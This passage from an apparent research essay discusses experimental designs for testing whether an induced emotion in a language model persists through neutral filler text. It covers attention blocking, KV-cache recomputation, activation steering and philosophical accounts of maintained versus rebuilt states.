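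Deleting the story moves everything after it 400 positions earlier. This matters in many models because an attention score depends partly on the distance between two tokens. The drainage text and the job offer stay the same distance apart, but both move closer to anything before the story, such as the developer's instructions. The difference between the second and third versions would then combine the effect of recomputing the filler with the effect of moving it. To avoid this, the experimenter can block the story instead of deleting it when the model recomputes the filler, and keep every token's original position number.

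Testing models like Kimi K3 takes one more step, because many of their layers carry a fixed-size state that attention blocking does not affect. In such a model, the 0.10 points left after blocking could come from that state as well as from the filler's keys and values. The experimenter can check this by replacing the state at the start of the job offer with the state from the matched-passage run.

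### What similar experiments have found with facts

No published study seems to have used these three versions to trace an induced emotion through neutral filler, but some have run very similar tests with facts. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 600 short histories in which later records replaced earlier ones. In one history, the earlier records list Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien, and a later record replaces him with Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers then asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records.

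The table shows how often the models answered such historical questions correctly. In the last column, the old record stays hidden and the model's cached representations stay the same, except that the later ones move to new positions.

| Model | Everything in place | Old record hidden | Hidden, later text recomputed | Hidden, later cache moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
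| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Hiding the old record lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points, and recomputing the later text lowered it by another 20 to 41. Much of the information the models needed was evidently in the representations of later tokens. Moving the cache made almost no difference, so the further loss came from recomputing the text, not the change in position. The accuracy that remained after recomputation doesn't measure how much information about the hidden link was in the wording, because the correct name still appeared in the text in 520 of the 600 cases.

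*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) reports an even more one-sided result. In Li's experiments, a rule lets a model cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and the order's status then changes. When Li updated only the cache entries for the status itself, Llama-3.1-8B's decision still followed the old status. When he recomputed everything after it, the decision changed completely. The model had apparently computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it in later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Copying the eight most influential positions from one run to another recovered 74% to 79% of the change in the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions.

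Li also copied the later tokens' cache from a run with the opposite conclusion, and the model followed that conclusion even though it contradicted the status in the prompt. The same method would work well here when the filler is fixed. The experimenter can copy the drainage tokens' keys and values from a run with the distressing story into a run with a matched passage of the same length. If the job-offer rating falls, the filler's representations are enough to produce an effect even with no distressing story to re-read.

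Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, suggest a way to narrow down further where the effect is held. After deleting one of two related facts, they recomputed only 2% of the text that followed, choosing passages relevant to the question. Five models then gave the correct answer in 90% to 100% of cases. In two of the models, recomputing whole passages worked far better than recomputing the same number of isolated tokens. An experimenter could recompute one paragraph of the drainage text at a time and see which paragraphs, when recomputed, reduce the spillover.

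These studies show that filler tokens can carry a lot of information, but emotional spillover may depend on them much less. Li's prompts contained the rule and the status, so the model could reach its decision before being asked for it. The job offer comes after the drainage text, so the drainage tokens cannot contain a conclusion about it. To affect the model's judgement of the offer, they would have to contain something more general, closer to a mood than to anything Li or Zhou and colleagues measured.

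The split may also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In one of Li's tests, Qwen3-8B ignored the updated status when it answered immediately, but always followed it when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it then re-read the status. A model that reasons about the job offer may rely more on re-reading than one that gives a rating immediately. The experimenter should test both ways of answering, and the block should cover the reasoning as well as the rating.

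### When the three parts do not add up

Subtraction gives misleading results if one source can replace another. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the answer depended on a word earlier in the prompt. When only the tokens between that word and the answer were prevented from attending to it, 90.6% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 25.3% when all later tokens were. Blocking the tokens in between had little effect while the model could still get the information directly from the word, but those tokens might matter much more if it couldn't.

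One source of the effect can also depend on another. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to copy a name from its context. The researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but still let the model attend to it when answering. For two kinds of prompt, the model then attended less to the name and failed to copy it. The surrounding words had apparently helped the model find the name. If drainage tokens help a model find the distressing story in the same way, the effect cannot be divided into fixed shares for re-reading and the filler's representations.

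Blocking attention to the story also increases the weight on the remaining tokens, because attention weights sum to one. If the story had 60% of a head's attention, blocking it multiplies every other token's weight by 2.5. The filler may then contribute more to the 0.10 points than it did in the ordinary run, in which case subtraction would underestimate how much of the effect comes from re-reading the story.

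A fourth version can test the assumption that the parts add up. The model recomputes the filler with the story blocked, then regains access to the story when it answers the question. If the assumption holds, the spillover should be 0.34, the sum of 0.30 for re-reading and 0.04 for wording. A spillover of 0.40 would mean that the filler's representations add nothing when the model can re-read the story, even though they have an effect when it can't. A spillover of 0.15 would mean that re-reading depends heavily on those representations. In either case, the experimenter should report all four spillovers instead of dividing the effect into shares.

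### Mentioning the topic again

Ending the filler with a neutral cue, such as "Some lighthouses still use lenses made in the nineteenth century", can show whether spillover that has faded to, say, 0.05 points comes back. For comparison, another set of runs should end with an equally neutral sentence about windmills.

If the lighthouse cue raises the spillover to 0.30 and the windmill cue leaves it at 0.05, information about the story was still available. The experimenter can then repeat the test while blocking attention to the story from both the cue and the question. If the spillover no longer returns, the cue had prompted the model to re-read the story; otherwise, the model must have drawn on something in the filler's representations.

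If the effect returns after the cue, that does not prove that there was never a maintained state. A person whose sadness has passed may become sad again when someone mentions the film that caused it, and a cue might renew a state in a model in a similar way. If the effect does not return, that is even weaker evidence, because the cue may have been too vague.

### Steering for a while, then stopping

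An experimenter can also induce an emotion without emotional text. While the model reads a neutral 400-token passage about lighthouse lenses, the experimenter adds a multiple of the "sad" vector to its activations, then stops before the drainage text begins. The comparison runs use the same words without this steering.

Sofroniew and colleagues showed that steering a short stretch of text can affect a later choice. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities, and steered it only at the tokens that named certain activities. They then calculated an Elo score for each activity, a rating based on how often the model chose it over others. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. But the model chose almost immediately after the steered tokens, and the choice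 was about the steered activities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through filler text or spread to an unrelated question.

Even when the emotional text is removed, the model may still be able to re-read the emotion. It computes keys and values from the steered activations, and these stay in the cache after the steering stops. The job-offer tokens could attend to the passage about lenses and pick up the sadness there. The experimenter needs to block attention to the steered passage during the test task, so that any remaining effect must have reached the question through the filler.

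The same experiment can show whether the effect passes from one part of the drainage text to the next. The software lets only the first 100 tokens of the drainage text attend to the steered passage, then blocks the question from attending to either the passage or those 100 tokens. Any remaining effect must have passed through later drainage text, which would be much harder to explain as re-reading.

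Steering needs its own controls because a large enough push in almost any direction can change a model's answers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether models report a "pain" vector added to their activations and compared it with vectors for joy, anger, calm, the ocean, bread and music, all scaled to the same strength. Random directions are also useful controls. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), steering with an unprocessed vector for pleasantness had less effect than the strongest random direction. After the researchers removed the main patterns found in neutral text from the vector, it had more effect than any random direction.

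The three sources predict different results across these tests:

| Test | Re-reading | Filler's representations | Filler's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the story | Spillover disappears | Spillover remains | Spillover remains |
| Delete the story and recompute the filler | Spillover disappears | Spillover disappears | Spillover remains |
| Mention lighthouses after the effect has faded | Spillover returns, unless attention to the story is blocked | Spillover may return even with the story blocked | No particular change |
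| Steer during a neutral passage, then block attention to it | No effect | Effect remains | No effect if the filler is fixed |

### Closed models

Outsiders can usually send text to closed models but cannot change the attention or the cache. They can still run the first and third versions by editing the conversation. In the example, this would attribute 0.04 points to the wording, but the second version would be needed to divide the other 0.36 between re-reading and the filler's representations.

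Swapping the replies, as described earlier, is better than deleting the story because the matched passage is the same length, so the later text keeps its position. The company's own caching should not interfere. According to Li, services normally reuse a cache only up to the first token that differs, so changing the story makes the model recompute everything after it.

Experimenters can also use cues and stories of different lengths to test closed models. If a lighthouse cue restores the spillover and the half-lag grows in proportion to the story's length, re-reading becomes the more likely explanation. An experimenter could strengthen this inference by running the same tests on an open-weight model and checking whether attention blocking confirms it there, though the closed model could still work differently.

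### When a summary replaces the story

Some software summarises old parts of a conversation to save space. If it then starts a new prompt containing only the summary, the model no longer has the story or any representations computed from it, so any remaining effect must come from the summary's words. A line such as "the keeper's daughter drowned" is itself emotional, so continued spillover would not be surprising. The experimenter can remove that line and see whether the rating recovers. If it doesn't, the summary's tone may be responsible.

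Other systems keep the cache that the model computed for the summary while it could still see the original text. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks, summarise each block and then hide it. With the original cache for the summaries, Qwen3-8B solved 66.1% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When the researchers recomputed the cache from the same summaries, it solved 50.8%. The model had trained only with the original kind of cache, which may explain some of the drop, but that cache also seems to have held useful information that the summaries' words did not.

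The researchers also hid a random five-digit passcode in one block. A probe applied to the cache of that block's summary identified 60% to 70% of the digits, although the summary contained nothing about the passcode. When applied to a later summary that could not attend to the block, the probe still identified 26.7% of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 23.0% in Qwen3-32B, compared with 10% for guessing. In a small model trained on artificial data, some of the signal lasted through seven such steps.

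A neutral-sounding summary could therefore still carry an effect of the distressing story if its original cache is kept. But the probe showed only that the digits were readable, not that the model used them. Comparing job-offer ratings when the summary's cache is kept and when it is recomputed would test for the effect directly.

### Whether an internal reading keeps its meaning

The activity of a "sad" emotion vector can change during the drainage text because the model now represents sadness differently, even if the effect of the story is the same size. The experimenter therefore can't reliably tell how long the effect lasts by measuring when the vector returns to normal, though this method may seem simpler.

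Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such changes for factuality. They identified a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones, then gave the model a scripted conversation in which an AI makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras. For questions about chakras, the separation reversed, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. For general science questions, it stayed roughly the same. Stories presented as fiction caused much weaker changes than conversations in which the model seemed to have played a role.

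The study tested directions for factuality and ethics, not emotion. If emotion vectors behave similarly, readings should be more reliable after a story about a lighthouse keeper than after a conversation in which the model has described itself as angry. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Experimenters who use steering should therefore apply it at the same point in every run and confirm that it has the expected immediate effect.

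Fitting the direction on examples from several contexts and lags would help but might not be enough. Lampinen and colleagues included examples in which the model had been told to give opposite answers, and the direction still reversed later. A more direct check is to add short sentences with a known emotion at each lag, in separate copies of the conversation, and measure how well the direction separates the happy sentences from the sad ones. Some of the sentences should be about lighthouses, since the direction may change most on text related to the induction.

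Suppose the reading for the distressing story falls from 1.0 to 0.4, but the gap between happy and sad test sentences also falls, from 2.0 to 1.0. Relative to the gap, the reading would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, a loss of 20% rather than the apparent 60%.

The layer and the stories used to build the vector also need to stay the same at every lag. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues built emotion vectors for two small models from two sets of stories in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026). For one model and one set of stories, the main direction among the vectors had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of pleasantness at its best layer, but near zero by layer 18. The direction that best represented pleasantness also depended on the stories. Choosing the clearest layer separately at each lag could easily create or hide a decline.

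Even a reliable vector can be misleading at a single token. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built vectors for the same 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B and looked for the tokens in ordinary documents where each was most active. The peak was on a structural token, such as a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the", in 51.5% of cases, compared with 66.0% for 200 random directions. Emotion vectors therefore peak on meaningful words more often than random directions do, but a peak on a comma is weak evidence that the model represents an emotion there.

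Commas and line breaks are also where Li found that models store conclusions, so a high "sad" reading at a line break in the drainage text could be a trace of the story or an effect that line breaks have in any text. Hollowell found that the vectors picked out emotional passages well even when they peaked in odd places, so the experimenter should average the reading over a whole passage. Comparing the same tokens after the distressing story and after the matched passage also removes any effect that appears in both runs.

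Random directions provide a further check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared them with a probe that distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use, and the random directions did no better than chance at any layer in six models. For the filler test, the experimenter can draw 200 random directions and measure the difference between the distressing and matched runs along each one at every lag. If the difference along the "sad" vector is larger than the difference along at least 190 of them, it is unlikely to reflect only a general change in the activations.

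Random directions are a fairly weak control because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Vectors for topics such as bread or the ocean, built from text in the same way as the emotion vectors, are a stronger one. If activations along the "bread" vector differ between the two runs as much as those along the "sad" vector, the result shows that the story had a lasting effect, but not that the effect is emotional.

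Different ways of reading an emotion can also give conflicting results about which emotions last. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* found that anger stayed readable longer than joy during a reply, while *From Encoding to Generation* found almost the reverse. In the second paper, the user's emotion was still the strongest match in 85% of replies to grateful messages but only 10% of replies to furious ones. The results probably differ because replies to grateful people often sound grateful too, while replies to furious people sound calm, and a probe can learn to associate that calm with anger but a vector for fury cannot. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance whether the reading should detect sadness itself or any sign that the model has read a sad story.

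## Interpreting the results: what counts as a maintained state

Five patterns of results are likely, and each has more than one possible explanation. In the table below, a *carried state* is one that reaches the test task through the filler, without the model re-reading the story. The table applies only if the story clearly changed the job-offer rating at lag zero.

| Result | Supports | Weakens | Leaves open |
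|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover decays fast | Brief semantic priming, or a state that ended quickly | A long-lasting mood; strong re-reading of the story | Whether there was a state at the start |
| Spillover decays slowly, but vanishes when the model can't attend to the story | Re-reading | A carried state | Whether re-reading produces an emotional state each time |
| Spillover decays slowly, and remains when the model can't attend to the story | A carried state, or the wording of the model's replies | Re-reading as the whole explanation | Whether the model carries an emotion or something else |
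| Spillover fades, then returns after a cue | Stored information that the cue helps the model find | The idea that the filler erased the effect | Whether there was a state before the cue |
| Emotional and unemotional content persist equally | A general tendency for earlier text to affect later answers | A special mechanism for emotion | Whether either effect involves a carried state |

If the effect fades quickly, that is evidence against a lasting mood, but not against a brief one like the sadness people felt after the slideshow. An effect that fades slowly could still be semantic priming, which can also last when both tasks depend on meaning.

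A memory and a mood could fade at the same rate by coincidence, so the lighthouse answers and the job-offer rating may have different causes even if they fade together. If blocking attention to the story removes the lighthouse answers but leaves the rating low, the two effects reach the test task by different routes.

### When the effect survives blocking

Spillover that remains after blocking would be the best evidence for a carried state, provided the filler was fixed text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows why fixed wording matters. Steering a model briefly at the start of its reply, often at a single token, produced much of the effect of steering it throughout. The early steering may have created a lasting internal state, or it may have changed the first few words, which then influenced the rest.

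Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ruled out the text's wording as an explanation for the models' choices. They had seven open-weight models write 12 short passages without steering, six about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The models then processed the same text again while the researchers steered their activations towards pleasant or unpleasant feelings, but only during the turns about one zone. Finally, with the steering off, the models chose which zone to continue in.

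Positive steering made the models favour the steered zone and negative steering made them avoid it, even though every word was the same. Stronger steering had a larger effect. The result was robust in five of the seven models.

A key-value cache can therefore hold an emotional trace that the text doesn't contain, but the trace doesn't look much like a mood. The researchers measured the preference for one zone over the other, so a mood that made both equally less attractive would not have shown up. The models' predictions about someone who had never been to either zone shifted as much as the models' own choices. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represented the feeling as a property of the zone rather than as a record of how they had felt there.

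The models could also attend directly to the steered passages when they chose, so the trace need not have been a carried state.

### Three views of re-reading

The hardest result to interpret is spillover that lasts through the neutral text but vanishes when attention to the story is blocked. Researchers could agree that the model was re-reading the story and still disagree about whether it was in an emotional state.

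A person who has had devastating news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues contrast this with their emotion vectors, which mostly follow the current text. An assistant that seems sad throughout a conversation may therefore be activating the same concept afresh at each step, perhaps by retrieving it from earlier tokens. The researchers think a model can effectively track a character's emotional state this way, without keeping any activity going. They suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for in these models, and leave open whether the difference matters.

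Goldenberg and Gross apply a stricter standard, based on how emotions work in people. Fear narrows attention to threats, speeds up decisions about them and affects what people remember, and these changes last long enough to shape a stretch of behaviour. They find no such reorganisation in Anthropic's results, where emotion representations influence the output as any other feature of the context would. They add that the computation for each token has a fixed structure. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly concludes that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete emotions.

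Although the model performs the same operations each time, its attention weights depend on the text, so a distressing story could change how much weight it gives to later information. This weakens the objection based on the model's fixed structure.

The experimenter can test this with a second version of the job offer, in which the company's future is secure. If the model rates the secure job 1.0 points higher than the risky one after the matched passage but 1.6 points higher after the distressing story, the story has made the risk matter more. If the story instead lowers both ratings by 0.7 points, it has changed the answers but not the weight of the risk. An increase in that weight that lasted through the filler would be some of the evidence that Goldenberg and Gross want, though they ask for changes across several systems.

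Their standard allows re-reading to be the cause. They accept that a group of people can have a collective emotion, spread across its members, if the group's attention and decisions change for the whole episode. They care about how processing changes, not what physical form the emotion takes.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) studies *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. He sets consciousness aside and asks whether models have states with the same causes and effects as pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Such states are *occurrent*, meaning they happen at a particular time. When you stub your toe, the pain starts sharply and slowly subsides, but your belief that stubbing a toe hurts was there before the pain and remains after it.

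Williams accepts that the activity of emotion vectors is occurrent because, unlike information stored in the weights, it rises and falls during a conversation. The key-value cache is harder to classify. Its entries for the story stay fixed, so they seem more like stored information, but any sadness-related activity they cause during the job-offer question would be occurrent. If so, a model that re-reads the story could have a series of brief states instead of one long one.

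Williams's main objection is that current experiments can't distinguish valence from other explanations. The model may instead be judging that something is bad, believing that someone is upset, or playing an upset character. Anthropic found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. Williams argues that this finding fits a model that has beliefs about people's emotions at least as well as it fits a model that has an emotion itself.

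### Tests beyond persistence

One of Williams's four proposed tests is close to the job-offer test. The experimenter collects ambiguous items that a model interprets positively about half the time, then steers the model towards positive or negative valence and checks whether its interpretations change. To test persistence, the experimenter would stop steering before the filler.

In a study by Lerner and Keltner, fear made people's judgements more pessimistic and anger made them more optimistic. If models work the same way, a frightening story should lower a model's rating of a risky job and an infuriating story should raise it. Both results would be hard to explain if the stories only activated negative concepts in general. But a model could still produce them by imitating what it has read about angry and frightened people.

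In the *painkiller test*, a model can press buttons that make its own activations more positive, make them more negative or leave them unchanged. It isn't told in advance what each button does. If negative activations work like pain, the model should tend to keep choosing the button that makes them more positive.

In a related experiment by Berg and Kaiser, one model, OLMo-2-32B, showed no general tendency to give itself positive steering. However, it regularly removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger and more often than it removed steering in random directions. This is better evidence of something like an unpleasant state than a gloomy answer would be. But the model had written text under the steering so that it could observe its own behaviour, and may therefore have reacted to its own words. Williams would avoid this by having the model choose without writing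 anything first, or by inserting fixed text.

Another test measures what lasts after steering ends. A model moves through a text maze with two kinds of tile, each marked with a meaningless symbol. The experimenter applies positive steering after the model chooses one kind and negative steering after it chooses the other, then stops steering. If the model keeps seeking the first kind, the lasting effect would be a preference learned from the steering, not the pleasant state itself. Similarly, someone may avoid a restaurant years after a bad meal without still feeling disappointed. A distressing story could also affect a model's later responses without the distress itself persisting.

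### The case for counting a rebuilt state

On one view, a state that the model rebuilds at every token counts as maintained if it influences unrelated judgements in the same way and for as long as a continuous state would, without anyone mentioning the story.

The argument is easiest to see with a simple mood variable. Subaharan gives a rule for updating one after each turn:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\alpha(\hat a_t-a_t)$$

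Here $a_t$ is the mood, $\hat a_t$ is the emotion estimated from the latest turn, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the mood changes. If the mood starts at zero, a second system could calculate the same value from the transcript, without storing a mood at all:

$$a_t=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{t}(1-\alpha)^{k-1}\hat a_{t-k}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, one distressing turn with a value of −1 followed by five neutral turns gives both systems a mood of −0.059. As long as the transcript is complete, you couldn't tell from their behaviour which system stores the mood and which recalculates it.

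A standard transformer can recompute a conversation's topic from the text, and we would still say that it keeps track of the topic throughout. It therefore seems arbitrary to deny that an emotional state is maintained just because the model recomputes it. People also renew bad moods by returning to distressing thoughts, and we still count these as moods.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares functional emotion with a laptop's memory, which we call memory because it stores information for later use, whether or not the laptop experiences anything. The comparison supports defining states by what they do. But a record also stores information for later use, so the comparison doesn't settle whether re-reading counts as a maintained state.

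### The case for calling it a record

Once someone deletes the distressing turn, the two mood systems no longer match. The stored mood stays at −0.059, but the recalculated mood becomes zero. A maintained state should outlast its cause, so an effect that lasts only while the model can re-read the text doesn't qualify. The story is still acting as a cause after the first reading, because the model can read it again at any later token.

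Records can also hold incompatible emotions at the same time. A model can keep track of one person's calm and another's anger, and retrieve each when that person comes up. A person's mood, by contrast, affects how they respond to whatever comes next, including things unrelated to its cause.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly objects to the idea that chatbots have continuous minds. He writes that "the only kind of continuity during a conversation is a textual record", and points out that different data centres may process successive replies. He compares this to a doctor taking over a colleague's patient. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, agree that clinical notes don't make two doctors psychologically continuous. But two runs of the same model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions,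 who presumably would be psychologically continuous.

They also argue that a character's mind emerges from the exchange between the user and the model, and that the conversation records its mental states. If so, a character could have a lasting state even if it relies on a record. Their argument assumes that something has mental states if attributing them is an efficient and reliable way to predict its behaviour, a theory they treat as plausible but don't defend. Even if the theory is right, describing the model as sad would need to predict more than describing it as able to re-read a sad story, and a lower job-offer rating fits both descriptions.

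### The upsetting letter

A woman who gets a letter from her brother saying that he never wants to see her again, and who rereads it all afternoon, would normally still be miserable between readings. Losing the letter wouldn't cheer her up at once. Her mood is lasting, though the letter keeps renewing it. The equivalent in a model would be spillover that survives blocking.

Now suppose that her distress ends whenever she looks away from the letter. She enjoys a colleague's joke as much as on any other day. Later, someone offers her a risky job, and she rereads the letter and turns the job down. The letter is a record that she consults, and she has a short bout of distress each time she reads it. It would be misleading to say that she was in a bad mood all afternoon, because that would wrongly predict her reaction to the joke.

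Suppose instead that she glances at the letter before every word she hears or speaks. The joke doesn't amuse her, and everything else that afternoon seems a little worse. Most people would say she had been upset the whole time, even if they knew her distress would end once someone took the letter away. Her distress is rebuilt with each glance, but it affects her as a mood would.

A colleague who reads the letter over her shoulder may understand that it is upsetting without becoming upset, so if he then advises her to refuse the job, his advice doesn't show that he is distressed. Similarly, a model's lower rating could come from a judgement about what it has read.

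The disagreement is therefore partly about what happens during the filler, which the experimenter can measure. If the drainage text is fixed, the experimenter can compare the model's next-word probabilities at the same point in the text after the distressing story and after the matched passage. For example, the model might give "fail" a higher probability after "The new pumps will probably" in one run than in the other.

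If gloomier words are more likely throughout the filler, and blocking the filler tokens from attending to the story removes the difference, this suggests that the model draws on the story again at each word. If only the job-offer rating changes, this suggests that the model consults the story only when it gives the rating. Text about drainage has few places where gloom could appear, so the experimenter should add some ambiguous sentences to the filler in both sets of runs.

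The comparison with a letter is imperfect because the woman didn't write the letter, whereas a model computes its own cache. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, steering changed the cache without changing the words, as if the woman had underlined the cruellest lines while she was upset and the underlining affected her each time she reread them. A cache can therefore preserve part of an earlier reaction as well as the text that caused it, but the preserved reaction has an effect only when the model reads it from the cache.

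When spillover vanishes under blocking, it therefore seems reasonable to call it a maintained state only if the story also affects how the model processes the filler. The state should be labeled as rebuilt, because removing the story and anything computed from it should end a rebuilt state at once, while a carried state could continue.

### Continuing a character

A third explanation is that the model is continuing a character set up by the conversation. Anthropic compares its model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. If a model has described itself as angry, as in the gambling experiment, staying angry keeps the character consistent. This explanation is weaker when the story is about a stranger, because nothing upsetting has happened to the model's own character. Long persistence alone can't rule it out, because a widow in a novel may still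 be grieving 50,000 words after the funeral. A model trained on such novels could even imitate her gradual recovery. A convincing performance also doesn't show how much has changed inside the model. When a model plays Darwin in 1882, it denies knowing about DNA, but *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that prompting a model to play such roles doesn't substantially change its internal representation of what is true. Williams suggests steering models towards different characters to see whether their apparent feelings change. In the filler test, the experimenter could switch the model to a new character before the job offer, keeping the story in the context window. If the spillover disappears, the model was probably continuing the earlier character's mood. If it remains, that explanation becomes less likely, although the model may not have fully adopted the new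 role.
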